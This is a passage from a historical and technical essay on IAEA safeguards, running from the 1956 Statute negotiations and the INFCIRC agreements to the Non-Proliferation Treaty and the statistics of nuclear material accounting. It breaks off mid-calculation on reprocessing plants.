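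The same amendment would have restricted the agency's accounts to the fissile material supplied for a project. Many reactors can run on natural uranium, which does not count as fissile material under the Statute. The agency's accounts would have omitted both the fuel for such a reactor and the plutonium it produced. France joined India in asking to leave out natural uranium and thorium. India also wanted each project agreement to determine which safeguards applied, which would have let some countries negotiate lighter ones, but it never proposed this as a formal amendment.

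James Wadsworth, the chief American delegate, led the reply. Plutonium and uranium-233 had few peaceful uses in 1956, so countries that kept them would mostly be storing them. The United States considered stockpiles spread across many countries a serious potential threat to peace. Safeguards would show that the material was still in storage, but a government that decided to build a bomb would already have the fissile material it needed. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had raised the same concern in 1946.

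The compromise became Article XII.A.5. The agency kept its accounts of natural uranium and thorium and its right to approve the method of chemical processing. A country could keep the by-products it needed for research or for reactors it was running or building, under continuing safeguards. The agency could require "deposit with the Agency of any excess" (English text reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). The agency had to return deposited material promptly when the country needed it for one of the permitted uses.

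Suppose a country's agency-assisted reactors have produced 100 kilograms of plutonium, and its laboratories and a plutonium-fuelled reactor under construction need 15. Under the April draft, the agency decides what happens to all 100 kilograms. Under the Indian amendment, all 100 stay in the country under inspection. Under the final text, the country keeps 15 and the agency may require it to hand over the other 85. If the country later starts building a second reactor that needs 40 kilograms, it can ask for that amount back.

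Bechhoefer and Stein thought the compromise ingenious and the American loss small, because few countries in 1956 had any use for plutonium and most of it would have to go to the agency. Their reasoning depended on the technology of the time, because each country names the research and reactors for which it needs the material, and the clause sets no limit on how many years of fuel it may count as needed. A government with an ambitious programme of plutonium reactors could therefore keep a large stock without breaking any rule. Even so, the agency gained a right to take custody of plutonium and uranium-233 made in the countries it helped, whereas Eisenhower's speech had proposed custody only of what governments chose to donate.

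Bhabha complained more broadly that safeguards would bind only the countries that had to ask for help. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, made the same argument. He told the conference that safeguards would be meaningful only as part of a general ban on nuclear weapons, and only if they covered the countries that gave assistance as well as those that received it. He argued that applying them only to recipients, which were mostly poor countries, violated sovereignty. He proposed instead that recipients submit reports and promise not to make weapons.

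The Americans could explain the danger of unsupervised plutonium but had little answer to the objection that the safeguards were unfair. Bechhoefer and Stein argue that supplying nuclear material without safeguards would soon have enabled many states to build weapons, while holding back civilian nuclear power would have kept poor countries short of energy. This supports inspecting the recipients, but it does not explain why American civilian reactors should be exempt, and Washington had no intention of accepting meaningful inspection of them. India still voted for the Statute, as did every other delegation.

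### What the Statute kept and what it dropped

The table compares the finished Statute with the two American proposals that preceded it. The numerals refer to the 23 articles in the IAEA's published text.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Eisenhower's speech, 1953 | Statute, 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages every dangerous activity | States keep their plants and all material they do not donate | States keep their plants; the agency may acquire facilities of its own (III.A.7, IX.I) |
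| Custody | The authority holds all bomb material | The agency stores what governments donate | Donors may keep material until it is needed (IX); the agency may call in surplus plutonium and uranium-233 (XII.A.5) |
| Supply | The authority is the only supplier | The agency allocates the donated material | The agency supplies approved projects (IX, XI); states may trade without it |
| Inspection | The authority visits licensed plants and looks for secret ones | Donors need no inspection | Inspectors cover assisted projects, and other activities only on request (III.A.5, XII.A.6) |
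| Punishment | Penalties fixed in advance | None | Loss of assistance and a call for the return of material (XII.C); suspension from membership rights (XIX.B) |
| Veto | No great power may shield a violator | Not mentioned | None on the Board (VI); the Security Council veto remains |

Under Article XII.C, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the country to correct it and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can stop assistance and ask for the agency's material back, but it cannot retrieve the material if the government refuses. Under Article XIX, the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation. None of these measures would deter a government that had already obtained what it wanted from the agency.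 Anything stronger would need the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto action against itself or an ally.

Several ideas from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report survived in the Statute. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have reviewed the designs of licensed reactors and visited them regularly, and the IAEA may do both at the projects it helps. Barnard and colleagues had wanted plants and stockpiles distributed among nations, so that no government could seize a decisive share. Under Article IX.H the agency must likewise avoid concentrating its stores in any one country or region. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested keeping the material on an island, where guards could dump it in the sea if someone tried to seize it.

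The American position in 1956 most resembled the 1946 plan on reprocessing. The 1946 plan put reprocessing entirely in international hands because it is the step at which plutonium becomes available for a bomb. In 1956 the Americans tried to control the same step without owning the plants. British officials agreed, and a Cabinet Office paper that Ozga cites concluded that the simplest and most effective safeguards would give the agency maximum control over chemical processing. The agency could in principle have gone further, since Article III.A.7 allows it to acquire its own plants where existing ones are inadequate or available only on poor terms. But it had no money for this, and Bechhoefer and Stein thought an agency enrichment plant unlikely for many years.

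### How far the failure of 1946 explains the result

The IAEA would not have been needed if the Baruch Plan had succeeded, but the timing suggests that the plan's failure in 1946 did not teach governments to give up ownership and settle for inspection. In 1952 France proposed replacing international ownership in the UN plan, the majority's version of the Baruch Plan, with continuous inspection of national plants. After six years of Soviet refusals, the United States still rejected the idea, according to Ozga, and repeated the case that Barnard and colleagues had made. It argued that national plants would make it harder to prevent diversion and find secret work, and that the French proposal did nothing about growing stockpiles. In the autumn of 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission was still considering, as a long-term goal, a modified plan with international ownership of fissile material and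 reprocessing plants.

Some evidence points the other way. Ozga cites a State Department memorandum of January 1950 that treated the choice as one between no control and "something different" from the UN plan. But the memorandum came after both the deadlock of 1948 and the Soviet test of August 1949, so it cannot show which had more effect.

Of the Baruch Plan's provisions, the penalties and the limit on the veto are the most likely to have been dropped because of the failure in 1946. Gromyko had refused any change to the Security Council veto, and between 1951 and 1953 American officials signalled that they could give up Baruch's demand for one. They also explained that ownership need not mean an international commercial monopoly. Both concessions answered Soviet complaints from the failed negotiations, but neither restarted the talks. The Soviet bomb also mattered, because it made penalties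 more dangerous to enforce. Strauss wrote in November 1953 that nobody could enforce an agreement against the Soviet Union without risking nuclear war.

The decision to leave weapons and weapons plants outside the agency owes more to the difficulty of verifying past production than to the failure of 1946. American analysts of the early 1950s still believed that the UN plan could control future production, but they could not verify how much material had already been made. They put the error in estimating a reactor's past output at between 5 and 20 per cent, and considered an enrichment plant's past output almost impossible to check. In November 1954 John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international affairs, concluded that the total abolition of nuclear weapons was an unrealistic aim and that the United States should abandon it. The failure of 1946 contributed by giving both sides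 years of unsupervised production, though a treaty signed in 1950 would have faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

The agency never became the sole supplier of nuclear material because the United States wanted to trade directly with other countries. The rewritten Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the industry and allowed transfers of fissile material to friendly countries under safeguards. That November, the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge assured the General Assembly that states would remain free to pass material to one another without the agency's consent. By the spring of 1957, before the agency existed, the United States had negotiated 41 agreements with 39 countries, most of them for research reactors. Ozga reports that American officials opposed making the agency a single global broker because this would undercut these agreements. They were concerned about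 British and Canadian competition and American prestige. International ownership would have prevented this trade, but even without it, the United States could have chosen not to compete with the agency it was founding.

Bechhoefer and Stein saw at once that if a supplier offered fuel on easier terms than the agency did, countries would go to the supplier, and the agency's inspectors would have little to inspect. The newer American agreements therefore contained safeguards much like those in the Statute, and the parties agreed to discuss having the agency administer them. The Soviet Union said it would supply other countries in return for only a promise of peaceful use.

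The Statute limited inspection to recipients because of objections to foreign inspection that predated the Baruch Plan's failure in 1946. Gromyko had called the inspections proposed in the 1940s incompatible with state sovereignty, and Zarubin used the same argument in 1956. India feared outside control of its economic development. The nuclear powers also had reservations. Britain's civilian and military programmes shared plants, so inspectors in one would have seen the other. The Statute's narrow reach is therefore better explained by concerns about sovereignty, which had also helped defeat the Baruch Plan, than by the plan's failure.

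Ozga's archival evidence supports this reading. Early in 1956 American and British officials were interested in giving the agency control over all nuclear projects in countries without nuclear weapons. With Canada, they also considered requiring countries that received help to renounce the bomb. They gave up the wider control because other governments would not accept such unequal terms. They dropped the pledge because they expected the French in particular to complain of a double standard, and because verifying it would have required the agency to search for secret work. Under the Statute as signed, a country could ask the agency for a research reactor, admit inspectors to it, and build a bomb from its own uranium at another site without violating any agreement with the agency.

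## From fuel supplier to inspectorate, 1957–1972

Under the Statute, a country had to admit inspectors only if it wanted something from the agency, and in 1957 the agency's main offer was nuclear fuel. Within a few years it was clear that hardly any country would get its fuel there. Governments came to accept inspection because the countries that sold reactors began to make it a condition of sale, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required it of every member without nuclear weapons.

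### A bank that held no uranium

On paper the agency was well supplied. Eisenhower had promised it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in 1956, and the Soviet Union pledged 50 and Britain 20. The United States also promised to match whatever other members made available before July 1960. Matching the Soviet and British pledges alone added 70 kilograms, for a total of 5,140. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Ceylon offered natural uranium or thorium.

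Eisenhower had described governments giving up part of their stockpiles, but the contracts of 11 May 1959, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (1959), gave the agency only an option to buy the pledged uranium. Each government would keep its uranium at home until the agency asked for it, and could then ship it straight to the country that wanted it. The agency or the recipient would have to pay. The Soviet Union promised the lowest international price, Britain the best terms it gave any foreign customer, and the United States the price it charged at home, with up to $50,000 worth a year free for research and medicine. The uranium would normally contain no more than 20 per cent uranium-235, far below the level usual in weapons.

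It almost never used the option. According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, practically none of the material ever went to Vienna, and the agency needed neither a store nor guards. Fischer was an insider who had helped negotiate the Statute and handled the agency's external relations until 1981, but he writes candidly.

Japan made the first request, for three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor. The agency invited tenders, and Canada supplied the uranium free of charge. None of it came from the three big pledges, which were all for enriched uranium. The IAEA conceded in its bulletin article *Supply of Nuclear Materials* that the procedure had been rather ad hoc. Canada and Japan also wanted to get inspection started. In January 1959 the Board approved safeguards for the Japanese reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

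Few other customers followed. Nuclear power was developing more slowly than expected and prospectors had found unexpectedly large amounts of uranium, so fuel was not scarce. Buyers could also get it more simply and quickly by going directly to the supplier, at no greater cost. Mexico and Yugoslavia later obtained American power reactors through the agency, probably because they preferred not to be seen buying from a superpower, but the agency was the supplier only in law. When a 1978 American law required Washington to renegotiate its supply agreements, a party of Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors came to Vienna to protest. The Director General raised the matter with the American vice-president, without success.

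The United States, which had done most to create the agency, also did most to make its fuel bank unnecessary. It had signed dozens of bilateral agreements before the agency opened, and it still preferred them afterward. Fischer gives two reasons. The agency had no working safeguards system, and bilateral agreements let the American government choose its partners, with congressional oversight, whereas the agency would have had to serve any member that applied. Sterling Cole, the former congressman who was the agency's first Director General, complained that his own country was undercutting him.

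His worst defeat came in 1958 over Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European countries, which had its own inspectors and legally owned its members' fissile material. Outside North America and the Soviet Union, only Western Europe was planning nuclear power on a large scale. Washington agreed to supply the six countries and to let Euratom inspect them. Cole telegraphed Eisenhower in protest. The American member of the agency's Board, Robert McKinney, warned the State Department that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

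The State Department replied, in effect, that European unity mattered more, since it would tie West Germany to its neighbours. The department could also point out that Euratom had inspectors at work and the agency had none. The agreement kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also removed the Soviet Union's best reason for supporting them, because Moscow distrusted West Germany more than any other country and had little use for an agency that could not inspect West German reactors.

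### Rules for one reactor at a time

The fight over safeguards resumed inside the agency. In June 1958 India, with Soviet backing, proposed delaying the creation of a safeguards division, but lost by 17 votes to 6. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the division's first staff. *Five-Power Discussions (1959)* summarizes talks in London at which officials from Australia, Canada, South Africa, Britain and the United States tried to agree on a common safeguards policy for their own exports and the agency's projects. A State Department account of the Board's first formal debate on safeguards, held that June, describes the Indian governor as an able leader of the opposition. The Soviet Union took little part in the debate.

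The suppliers needed general rules to avoid arguing about every shipment separately, as the Board had done over Japan's three tons. The rules came in three documents, still known by their numbers in the agency's series of information circulars (INFCIRC).

| Document | Date | What it covered | What the country promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | 1961 | Reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and their fuel, where an agreement required it; larger reactors from 1964 | Not to use them for any military purpose |
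| INFCIRC/66 | 1965 | Reactors of any size named in an agreement; reprocessing plants from 1966 and fuel factories from 1968 | The same |
| INFCIRC/153 | 1971, corrected reprint 1972 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities | Not to divert it to nuclear explosives |

The Board adopted INFCIRC/26, the Agency's first safeguards document, in January 1961, after the General Conference had taken note of the draft by 43 votes to 19. The document covered reactors of up to 100 megawatts, a limit meant for research reactors. A natural-uranium reactor of that size could still make enough plutonium for several bombs a year. Such a reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat, or some 30 kilograms over 300 days at 100 megawatts.

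The rules for inspectors, which the Board approved five months later, were much more restrictive than the Statute, which gives inspectors access at all times. Under the 1961 rules, the agency had to give at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, including the inspectors' names, the time and place of their arrival and the items they would examine. A government could refuse an inspector, and it could choose the route by which inspectors entered the country. A week's notice does little harm if the operator cannot replace missing fuel in that time, but it is a more serious weakness if the operator can borrow fuel from a second, uninspected plant.

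Governments were uneasy about letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories and factories. The countries with the largest nuclear industries were exempt, but the United States volunteered three research reactors and a power reactor so that the agency could practise inspecting. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a very small research reactor in Norway.

In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, startled the Board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. It had spent five years opposing them. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French governor, attributed the change to the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union also had cause to regret helping China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was West Germany's growing nuclear programme,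 though he has no Soviet documents to prove it. His explanation best fits the earlier Soviet behaviour, since the Euratom agreement had left the agency's safeguards as Moscow's only prospect of having outsiders look at German reactors.

With both superpowers in favour, the Board wrote INFCIRC/66 within a year and gave it unanimous final approval in 1965. The United States now told its bilateral partners that agency inspectors would replace American ones. Every partner except Japan objected strenuously. They knew the American inspectors and got on with them, whereas the agency might send someone from a hostile country. But many of the agreements were due for amendment, and the partners still depended on American fuel, so they gave way. Britain adopted the same policy as the United States.

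Governments did eventually accept inspection to obtain nuclear supplies, as the drafters of the Statute had hoped, but the leverage belonged to the governments that had the fuel, and the agency inspected on their behalf. By June 1964 it had safeguards agreements with 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. Six years later the Board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and 4 other plants. By then the yearly safeguards budget had risen to $1,272,000, from $354,000 in 1965.

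Agreements of this type still left the gap that India had pointed out at the Statute conference in 1956. The safeguards were "facility oriented", as the IAEA later put it, though they also followed the fissile material that a safeguarded plant produced. A country could build a second reactor itself, with its own uranium, and use all of that reactor's plutonium for bombs without breaking its agreement.

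### The treaty of 1968

Closing the gap required countries to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, including those they had developed without outside help. No supplier could demand that in return for a single reactor, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty obtained it by other means.

Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons grew during the 1960s. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, there were rumours about Israel's nuclear programme, and President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Ireland had been urging a treaty at the United Nations since 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union each produced a draft in 1965. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

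The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All others promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive, and under Article III they must accept IAEA safeguards on all source and fissile material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. Source material means natural uranium and thorium, so safeguards also cover the fuel from which plutonium is made. The same article bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment designed for handling it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply. The duty to accept inspection therefore no longer depends on whether a country has asked for nuclear assistance.

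In return, the countries without weapons obtained a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. The developing ones also asked for access to nuclear technology, and the treaty promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. West Germany, Japan and Italy expected to compete with American and British firms in selling reactors and fuel, and feared that inspection would slow their plants down and expose their trade secrets while their competitors were not inspected.

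The United States and Britain answered by offering to open their own civilian plants to the agency, except where national security was involved. This voluntary offer mattered more as a gesture to West Germany and Japan than as inspection. It could not check American and British weapons programs, because the weapons plants stayed closed, and the agency could not afford to inspect every civilian plant in two such large industries. The Australian governor, Maurice Timbs, proposed that it choose the plants with the most advanced technology or the greatest importance for trade, and change the selection from time to time so that no competitor suffered for long. In practice the agency never had the money to inspect more than a few plants in each country.

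### What the inspectors could do: INFCIRC/153

The treaty required countries that had joined by March 1970 to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and finish within another 18 months. The Board therefore set up a committee open to all members to write a model agreement. Forty-eight governments took part, and between June 1970 and March 1971 they produced the 116 paragraphs known as INFCIRC/153. Agreements that follow it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

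The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) defines the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to explosives "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Each part of this definition narrows the inspectors' task or makes it more practical. Inspectors are responsible for detecting diversion, but not for stopping it. They have to detect it soon enough to be useful, and only when the amount is large enough to matter. Because the definition includes "purposes unknown", the agency does not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb.

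Inspectors would work mainly by checking the accounts each country keeps of its nuclear material, partly through measurements of their own. Japan had proposed that the agency check only how each country's accounting system operated, without verifying its results. Under that proposal, a government could have passed inspection with well-run but false accounts. The United States and the Soviet Union, who agreed through most of the talks, insisted on independent measurement and won.

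The industrial countries got most of what they wanted on access. In routine inspections, inspectors may visit only "strategic points" agreed beforehand for each plant, such as the places where material enters, leaves or is stored. The text describes these as the points the agency needs to do its work, so in principle the limit should not leave material unchecked. But it keeps inspectors out of the rest of the plant, where a firm may have a process it wants to protect. The agency must also keep its requests for information to a minimum, avoid hampering the country's economic development, and get the government's consent to each inspector it sends.

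Two other kinds of inspection allow wider access. Ad hoc inspections take place chiefly at the beginning, when the agency checks a country's first declaration of what it holds, and Fischer describes access then as in effect unrestricted. Special inspections are for cases where routine visits leave a question open. The text does not restrict where inspectors may go on these visits if the government agrees or the Board decides that the visit is urgent and essential for showing that no material has been diverted. The Board can call on a government to admit the inspectors without delay, even while the two are in dispute about it.

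If the government refuses, the Board may report it to the Security Council without proof that it diverted plutonium. The Board need only find that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. This puts much of the burden on the government to supply enough evidence to clear itself. The text also requires the Board to give it every reasonable chance to do so.

The agreement has other limits. Inspection does not cover uranium in mines or ore-processing plants, and begins in full only when the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Uranium-exporting countries had pressed for this. In 1946, by contrast, Barnard and colleagues had wanted control to start at the mine. A country may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine reactor, after telling the agency how much material is involved and for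 how long. The agreement ends if the country leaves the treaty.

Ozga sees the result as a system of national plants under international inspection, which the analysts of the 1940s had considered and emphatically rejected. She argues that governments knew their compromises weakened the system but thought an imperfect one better than none. This is a fair description of the committee's work, because if its members had insisted on stronger rights on paper, West Germany and Japan would probably have stayed out of the treaty.

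Even after the model agreement was finished, Japan and the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons held out for better terms, refusing to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what they would have to accept. The Europeans had apparently instructed their negotiators to leave the safeguards to Euratom, with the agency making only spot checks on its work. The agency refused, and the two sides settled on a scheme in which both inspect, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days at each plant. The agency promised Japan similar treatment if it set up a national system as competent and independent as Euratom's. The agency justified these arrangements on technical grounds, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction", but it made them to secure ratification. The agreements took effect only in 1977.

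Once they did, the agency distributed its effort according to the amount of nuclear material in each country, so the heaviest inspection fell on Japan, Canada, and West Germany and its Euratom partners. A country with one research reactor and an interest in weapons saw inspectors far less often.

### Did the help spread the bomb?

Supplying reactors had always been the way to make inspection acceptable, and the Soviet Union had warned in 1954 that reactors make plutonium whatever their purpose. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokharan, in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fischer wrote in 1997 that it was the only nuclear test to date to use material from a reactor designed and supplied solely for peaceful use.

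India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency had no safeguards on CIRUS, so its inspectors had no right to be there and had missed nothing. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor peacefully, and it said it had kept that promise because the explosion was a test for mining and earth-moving. Canada considered the test a breach of their agreement. When Pakistan raised the matter at the Board in June 1974, every governor who spoke except India's expressed concern, but nobody proposed condemning the test.

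India's defence exploited a weakness in the older agreements, in which countries promised only to avoid any "military purpose". A nuclear device for digging canals is technically almost the same as a bomb, so a country could claim to be keeping this promise while it learned how to make a bomb. In 1975 the agency had Spain, which was also outside the treaty, confirm in an exchange of letters that safeguarded material could not go into explosives of any kind. Later agreements put this in the text, an easy fix that could not take back the knowledge and plutonium India had already obtained.

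Knowledge can also pass from an inspected plant to an uninspected one, and the agency cannot track it as it tracks uranium. In the mid-1970s West Germany sold Brazil a uranium enrichment method that proved uneconomic. It used the same corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride, as the more practical centrifuge method, so engineers trained on one could apply their experience to the other. Fischer reports accounts that this happened in a parallel Brazilian programme that no inspector visited.

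Many countries received reactors and never tried to build a bomb, so single cases cannot show whether civil help generally led to weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. He argues that civil projects train people and supply equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels threatened. However, agreements are a rough measure of help, because a signed agreement may lead to a large reactor or to very little.

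In an exchange of letters, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and other critics questioned whether the association was causal. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, so the ambition may lead to the agreements rather than the reverse. Kroenig's own research had pointed to the danger of a narrower class of help, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants. The objection is serious, but it does not show that ordinary civil help is harmless. A government that wanted a bomb all along may still get one sooner because someone sold it a reactor, as India's case suggests.

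In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used records of the agency's technical cooperation projects and found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The finding is awkward for the agency, which offers such help partly as a reward for accepting inspection. But the same doubt about cause applies, because governments choose what to ask for. Most of the agency's aid has also gone to uses of radiation in fields such as medicine and farming, and all of it came to only about $24 million in 1981. Aid on that scale is more likely to be a sign of a government's interest in the fuel cycle than a source of funding for a weapons programme.

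The treaty's effect is hard to measure for a similar reason, since the countries most willing to join may be those that never wanted a bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this by comparing countries with similar estimated inclinations to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding depends on how well they estimated what governments privately wanted, and it rests on a small number of cases, because few countries have ever tried to build a bomb. Ratifying countries accepted the ban, the inspections and the promise of civil nuclear help together, so the study cannot separate the inspectors' effect from the rest.

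## Accounting for nuclear material, and where the method runs out

The 1972 model agreement committed the agency to the "timely detection" of diverted "significant quantities" of nuclear material but put no number on either phrase. To plan a visit, an inspector has to know how much missing plutonium counts as a problem and how many weeks he has to notice it, so the agency supplied figures for both.

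### How much, and how soon

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in processing and machining, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the bomb.

The agency derived its detection goals from conversion time, its term for how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the country had already built the workshops, tested the process and made every other component. The table combines the current quantities with the detection goals from the glossary's 2001 edition.

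| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

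According to the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but each of the agency's detection goals is at or beyond the long end of the range of conversion times. For separated plutonium, the goal exceeds the longest conversion time. A government that had prepared everything else could finish the metal parts in three weeks, while an inspector who noticed the loss on day 30 would still have met the goal. The agency may also allow itself more time in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear work.

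Critics have attacked the quantities too. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, of the material needed for a pure fission bomb. For a yield of 20 kilotons, about that of the Nagasaki bomb, the NRDC estimated that a country with low technical skill would need 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A country with high skill would need 3 kilograms of plutonium or 5 of uranium, and only 1 kilogram of plutonium for a one-kiloton bomb. Smaller significant quantities might also mean shorter conversion times.

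The agency's figures are for the material a bomb-maker starts with, including what is lost as waste, while the NRDC's cover only what ends up in the bomb. Six kilograms plus some waste is close to eight, so the agency's plutonium figure is reasonable for a first, crude weapon. For a country with skilled designers it is about twice as high as it should be, and the uranium figure looks high in either case. Lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would double the number of potential bombs in any given shortfall, but it would not help an inspector measure the shortfall.

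### The material balance

The agency's basic method resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, usually once a year, he stops work and measures what is there. Inspectors check a sample of his measurements and then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

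Suppose a fuel factory begins the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 780 and finds 214 at the end. The books show it should have 220, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kilograms.

Whether 6 kilograms matters depends on the form of the material. If the area holds items an inspector can count, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure means someone has made a mistake or taken something. Liquids, powders and gases almost never balance exactly, because scales and chemical analyses are always slightly off and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and equipment, where it is hard to measure. The MUF can also be negative, which means the operator has found more material than the records show. *Unsafeguardable* describes the plants that handle material in these loose forms as the hardest for the agency to safeguard.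 They are the enrichment plants, the reprocessing plants and the factories that make fresh fuel.

Repeating a measurement reduces random error, because high and low readings tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce systematic error, such as that from a scale that always reads half a per cent low. The agency expects the two kinds of error together to produce an uncertainty in the balance of 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plutonium fuel factory, 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 4 per cent for stored scrap and 25 per cent for stored waste. These figures are standard deviations, so about a third of balances will be off by more than that even when no material is missing.

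The inspector therefore needs a threshold above which he raises an alarm. At the fuel factory, the standard deviation is 4 kilograms, which is 0.5 per cent of 800 kilograms. If the errors follow a bell curve, the possible thresholds are as follows.

| Alarm if the shortfall exceeds | Chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing | Chance of an alarm when 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 16% | 84% |
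| 6.6 kg | 5% | 64% |
| 9.3 kg | 1% | 37% |
| 12 kg | 0.1% | 16% |

With these instruments, every reduction in false alarms means missing more real losses, and only better measurement can improve both rates. To catch a loss of 8 kilograms 95 per cent of the time with 5 per cent false alarms, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and the loss must be another 1.645 above the threshold. The loss must therefore be at least 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be no more than 2.4 kilograms.

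The agency has generally preferred few false alarms. The 2001 glossary puts the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example. An alarm obliges the agency to investigate a government that may have done nothing wrong. If it checked a hundred balances a year at a 5 per cent rate, it would have about five false alarms even if every country were honest.

### A store of sealed items

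Counting works best for material in storage. A vault might hold 400 sealed cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms, so the inspector wants to be fairly sure of noticing if four cans don't match the records, but doesn't have time to examine all 400.

If he checks *n* cans at random out of *N*, any particular can escapes him with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All four bad cans escape him with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)⁴. Setting this equal to the risk of failure he will accept, β, and solving for *n* gives the agency's sampling formula:

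n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

*D* is the number of items that would have to be bad for a significant quantity to be missing, which here is four. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1 and its fourth root is 0.562, so *n* is 400 × (1 − 0.562), which rounds up to 176 cans.

| Chance of finding at least one bad can | Cans to check out of 400 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22 |
| 50% | 64 |
| 90% | 176 |
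| 95% | 211 |

The agency uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. The inspector's sample has to grow with the store, unlike an opinion poll, which can question a thousand people whatever the size of the country. With 800 cans he would need to check 351, because he is still looking for only four bad ones. The sample also depends on how much each can holds. If each held 8 kilograms, he would be looking for a single bad can and would have to check 360 of the original 400.

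The operator and the agency measure a can once, and the inspector seals it. After that he only has to check the seal for tampering, a yes-or-no test that is much faster than measuring the plutonium again. The formula assumes that he recognizes every bad can he checks. If he recognized only four out of five, checking 176 cans would give him an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 90. Where instruments are imperfect, the agency divides the sample between quick, rough measurements and a smaller number of precise ones.

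Repeated visits can make up for small samples, although slowly. An inspector who checks 22 randomly chosen cans every month has about a 93 per cent chance of finding the problem within a year, if the bad cans stay where they are. But he needs three visits to reach even odds, and the goal for separated plutonium is detection within one month. The low level therefore gives only weak evidence about what happened last week.

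### A plant that handles 800 tonnes of used fuel a year

A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid, and until the separated plutonium is in cans, there is nothing to count or seal. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what this means for a plant the size of the one Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, returned to the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), which argues against such plants.

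Used fuel is a little under 1 per cent plutonium, so 800 tonnes contain about 7,500 kilograms. An error of 1 per cent is a standard deviation of 75 kilograms. Miller used the formula

E = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium processed between stock checks

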